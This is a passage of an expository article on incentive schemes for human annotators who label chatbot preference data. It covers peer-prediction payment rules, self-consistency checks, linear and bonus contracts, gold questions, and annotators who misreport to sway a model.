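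Pay would also be less predictable. NVIDIA's published comparisons average 19 to 32 labels per annotator. Suppose an annotator in the running example honestly judges 25 answers under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, at $6.25 a point. Her pay averages $12.50, with a standard deviation of about $20, so roughly one honest annotator in four would have a negative total. Luck matters much less for someone who judges thousands of answers.

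### When a taste reveals nothing about other people

Differences in taste are a more basic obstacle. Suppose two chatbot answers are equally accurate, but one is short and the other long. Annotators know from experience that 70 percent of people prefer short answers and 30 percent prefer long ones. An annotator therefore learns nothing about her peers from her own taste. Whichever answer she prefers, she expects any given peer to prefer the short one with probability 0.70.

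Since both annotators expect the same reports from their peers, each expects the same payment as the other for reporting "short", and likewise for "long". Honesty can be strictly best for both only if one expects more for "short" and the other expects more for "long", which no payment based on peers' reports can achieve. In Miller and colleagues' terms, the signals are not stochastically relevant.

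If peers are honest and every comparison is between a short and a long answer, the average payments are as follows:

| Rule | Reporting "short" | Reporting "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, one point per match | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First peer prediction rule, quadratic score | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0 | 0 |
| Peer truth serum, with α at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BTS, information score | 0 | 0 |

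Output agreement gives people who prefer long answers a reason to lie. Under the other rules, they earn the same whether or not they are honest. Nobody has a financial reason to read the answers either, so even a slight wish to save effort is enough to make an annotator click at random.

The incentive to be honest returns if annotators are unsure how many people share their preference. Suppose they think it equally likely that 50 percent or 90 percent of people prefer short answers. An annotator who prefers the short answer then expects a peer to prefer it too with probability 0.76, while one who prefers the long answer expects a peer to prefer the short one with probability 0.57. Under the first peer prediction rule, an honest report scores higher on average than a false one by the square of the difference between these probabilities, or about 0.036 points.

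As annotators get to know the crowd, this incentive weakens. If experience narrows the possibilities to 65 and 75 percent, the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.012. The requester would then have to pay 256 times as much per point to provide the same incentive.

A requester could avoid the problem by rewarding annotators with something other than money. In the version of choice-matching that gives out consumer products, an annotator who prefers long answers has a reason to say so if she expects others who prefer them to share her taste in products. Giving out products would be awkward for a company with thousands of annotators.

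Most comparisons involve both quality and taste, and peer-based rules reward only what annotators have in common. Chen and colleagues designed two rules for comparisons and rankings, but neither allows for two groups with opposite tastes.

### Paying the minority

BTS treats minorities better than output agreement does, because it compares how common an answer is with how common people predicted it would be, instead of rewarding a match with the majority. Take the annotator who prefers the long answer and thinks that either 50 or 90 percent of people prefer the short one. Under output agreement, she expects to match her peer 57 percent of the time if she lies and 43 percent if she is honest. Under BTS with a large crowd, she expects an information score of 0.20 for honesty and -0.19 for siding with the majority. If everyone knows how tastes divide, BTS neither rewards nor penalizes her honesty.

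This protection is hard to use in ordinary labeling. The original BTS needs a large group to answer the same question, and NVIDIA, for example, had at most five people per comparison. The method would suit a survey in which hundreds of people judge the same few comparisons to show how their preferences are split.

Paying for agreement can remove disagreement from the data altogether. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that people may suppress an opinion if they expect to be in the minority. If 70 percent of people prefer short answers and everyone labels honestly, the Bradley-Terry model scores short answers 0.85 higher than long ones. If the minority hides its preference, every label favors the short answer, and the best-fitting score difference has no upper limit. The chatbot would then learn to give everyone short answers, although 30 percent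 of people prefer long ones.

Whether this matters depends on what the company wants from its annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- Extension. Annotators apply the designers' own preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers' answers are then a fair test of the work, and spot checks are a natural basis for pay.
- Evidence. Annotators help to establish something, such as whether an answer is true. Agreement then suggests that they have found it, which is where peer-based pay fits best. They can also provide evidence of what the public thinks.
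- Authority. Annotators decide how the chatbot should behave, as representatives of the public.

Coyne argues that when annotators represent the range of public opinion or decide on the public's behalf, a company should not judge them by agreement with each other or with the designers. He recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and designing a process for each. For example, a company could use peer-based pay for questions about whether an answer contains an error, and flat pay for questions about which style people prefer.

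### Checking annotators against themselves

Flat pay for questions of taste still gives annotators no reason to read the responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests checking whether each annotator agrees with herself, which the researchers call self-consistency monitoring. The company shows her some comparisons twice, without telling her which, and counts how often she gives the same label.

In their model, the annotator judges a share η (eta) of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. When she is careful, she prefers the first answer with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it. An expert who labels the same comparison prefers the first answer with probability p_e. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

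(1 + cη) / 2,

where c is the average of 4 × (p - 1/2) × (p_e - 1/2).

If p and p_e are both 0.70, c is only 0.16. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who tosses a coin for a fifth of the comparisons agrees 56.4 percent. An expert would have to check about 10,000 comparisons to tell them apart with a 5 percent risk of error either way. If p and p_e are both 0.95, the agreement rates are 90.5 and 82.4 percent, and about 190 checks are enough.

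Liu and colleagues used reward models to estimate p in four real datasets. On three of them, even the best possible test would need between 100 and 500 checks per annotator. On the fourth it would need far fewer, because most comparisons have a clear winner. An annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, so experts would have to repeat a large part of the work. The company would also have to find a way to check the experts.

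Under self-consistency monitoring, an annotator repeats her label with probability

(1 + (1 - δ)η) / 2,

where δ (delta) is the chance that a careful annotator's second label is no better than a coin toss. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats her label 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful with 80 percent of comparisons repeats it 86 percent of the time. The company can tell them apart with roughly 100 repeated comparisons, however unusual their tastes are. Even so, the method suits people who label for weeks better than those who contribute 20 or 30 labels.

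Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small, but they did not measure it with real annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt this assumption, arguing that people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot from the context. If δ were 0.5, the company would need about 860 repeats instead of 100. The company could also mistake a careful person with weak preferences for a careless one. In the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

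### A bonus for passing, or pay in proportion

Liu and colleagues consider two ways to base pay on n checked labels. Under a binary contract, the annotator receives a fixed wage, plus a bonus if enough of the labels pass. Under a linear contract, her pay rises with the share that pass. They compare both contracts with an ideal in which the company can see η directly. The contracts fall short of this ideal mostly because the results of the check depend partly on luck. Annotators in the model dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept an imperfect test.

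For large n, the shortfall shrinks at the following rates:

- Binary contract: in proportion to 1 / √(I × n × log n).
- Linear contract: in proportion to 1 / (I × n).

Here I = c² / (1 - c²η²) is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one checked label provides about η, the level of care the company wants. Under self-consistency monitoring, c is 1 - δ. Raising n from 100 to 400 reduces the shortfall by 75 percent under a linear contract and by 56 percent under a binary one. Liu and colleagues proved that no contract can achieve a faster rate than the linear one.

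The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to the test. A careful annotator who was almost certain to pass could relax a little and still expect to pass, so she settles just above the pass mark, where she can still miss the bonus through bad luck. Earlier theory found that the shortfall under a binary contract shrinks exponentially, but it assumed annotators had only a few fixed levels of effort to choose from.

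These rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not how large it is, so a bonus could still do better when n is small. In a follow-up paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues add that a linear contract gives the company less control over how much effort annotators put in.

If annotators do not mind risk, a linear contract reaches the ideal no matter how few labels the company checks. Suppose an annotator judges 1,000 comparisons, and judging each one carefully takes effort she values at 50 cents. If δ is 0.1, the company has to offer her a little over $1,111 times the share of repeated labels that match. She then earns about $1.06 per comparison by being careful. If the company compared her labels with an expert's instead, on comparisons where tastes split 70 to 30, she would earn an average of about $3.63 per comparison.

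The model's weak point is its assumption that careless annotators label at random. A real careless annotator might always choose the longer answer, which takes no reading and produces the same label whenever a comparison is repeated. She would earn the full $1,111, while the careful annotator would earn $1,056 on average. Under peer-based rules, following a cue like length pays only if other annotators follow it too, but under self-consistency monitoring a single annotator can profit from it alone. Annotators who remember their earlier labels could also repeat them without thinking again. Liu and colleagues tested self-consistency monitoring with calculations and simulations, not with people.

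### Gold questions for preferences

To catch annotators who are consistent but careless, a company can mix in gold questions, which are comparisons with a known answer. The follow-up paper describes an automatic way to find comparisons whose answer is nearly certain. A reward model estimates the probability that people prefer one response over the other, and the company picks the comparisons with probabilities closest to 0 or 1, which human experts can then review. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the existing label in more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. An annotator who looks only at length may still pass, especially if the reward model has also learned a bias toward long responses.

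Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions with 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half saw real gold questions, which looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone received a fixed payment and could earn a bonus half as large by getting both gold questions right.

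| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions: both gold answers right | Accuracy on other questions: at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The real gold questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. With only 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both halves could earn the same bonus, so the trial does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the trial is weak evidence about labels that depend on taste.

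A company can also check annotators without a known answer for each item. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preference labels from ordinary chatbot users and estimating the labels' quality by showing each user answers from two models, one of which is known to perform better. A user who clicks at random will choose the better model only half the time, but one who recognizes that model's style could choose it without reading the answers.

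### Annotators with a stake in the model

Ordinary users may care how the finished chatbot behaves because they will use it. Professionals might have a reason to spoil the data if the model could replace them. Katya had lost work to ChatGPT and found it depressing to be asked to train a model to do her job, although she came to like the work.

*How Humans Help LLMs* summarizes Hao and Duan's 2024 model, in which annotators report how strongly people prefer one answer to another and misreport to sway the result. Suppose a company averages three annotators' views of how often its chatbot should give a short answer. Two say 40 percent, and the third believes 60 percent. Her honest report would make the average about 47 percent, but claiming 100 percent would raise it to the 60 percent she wants.

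In Hao and Duan's method, the company learns over many rounds which annotator is the most accurate, and tries to lose as little as possible compared with relying on that person from the start. This makes sense when questions have correct answers, but in matters of taste no annotator is more accurate than another.

A simpler defense is to use the median report instead of the average. In the example, the median is 40 percent whatever the third annotator says. But a reward model learns from the share of labels each answer receives, and that share works more like an average. NVIDIA's filter offers some protection because it drops labels far from the others, but it also drops sincere minority opinions.

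Peer-based pay can outweigh an annotator's small stake in the outcome when annotators judge a shared quality. In the running example, an annotator who hides a flaw loses an average of 0.40 points under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, or $2.50 at $6.25 a point. She will report the flaw unless hiding it is worth more than that to her. When everyone knows that tastes split 70 to 30, a lie costs her nothing, so even the smallest stake can make her misreport. Self-consistency monitoring would not detect the lie, because she can repeat it. Gold questions would not help either if she answers the obvious ones honestly and lies about the rest.

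If annotators represent the public, having a stake in the outcome is not a fault, since voters have one too. Coyne's main condition for giving annotators this authority is that the company choose them at random or as a representative sample. Specialists whom a labeling company chose for their degrees do not meet that condition.
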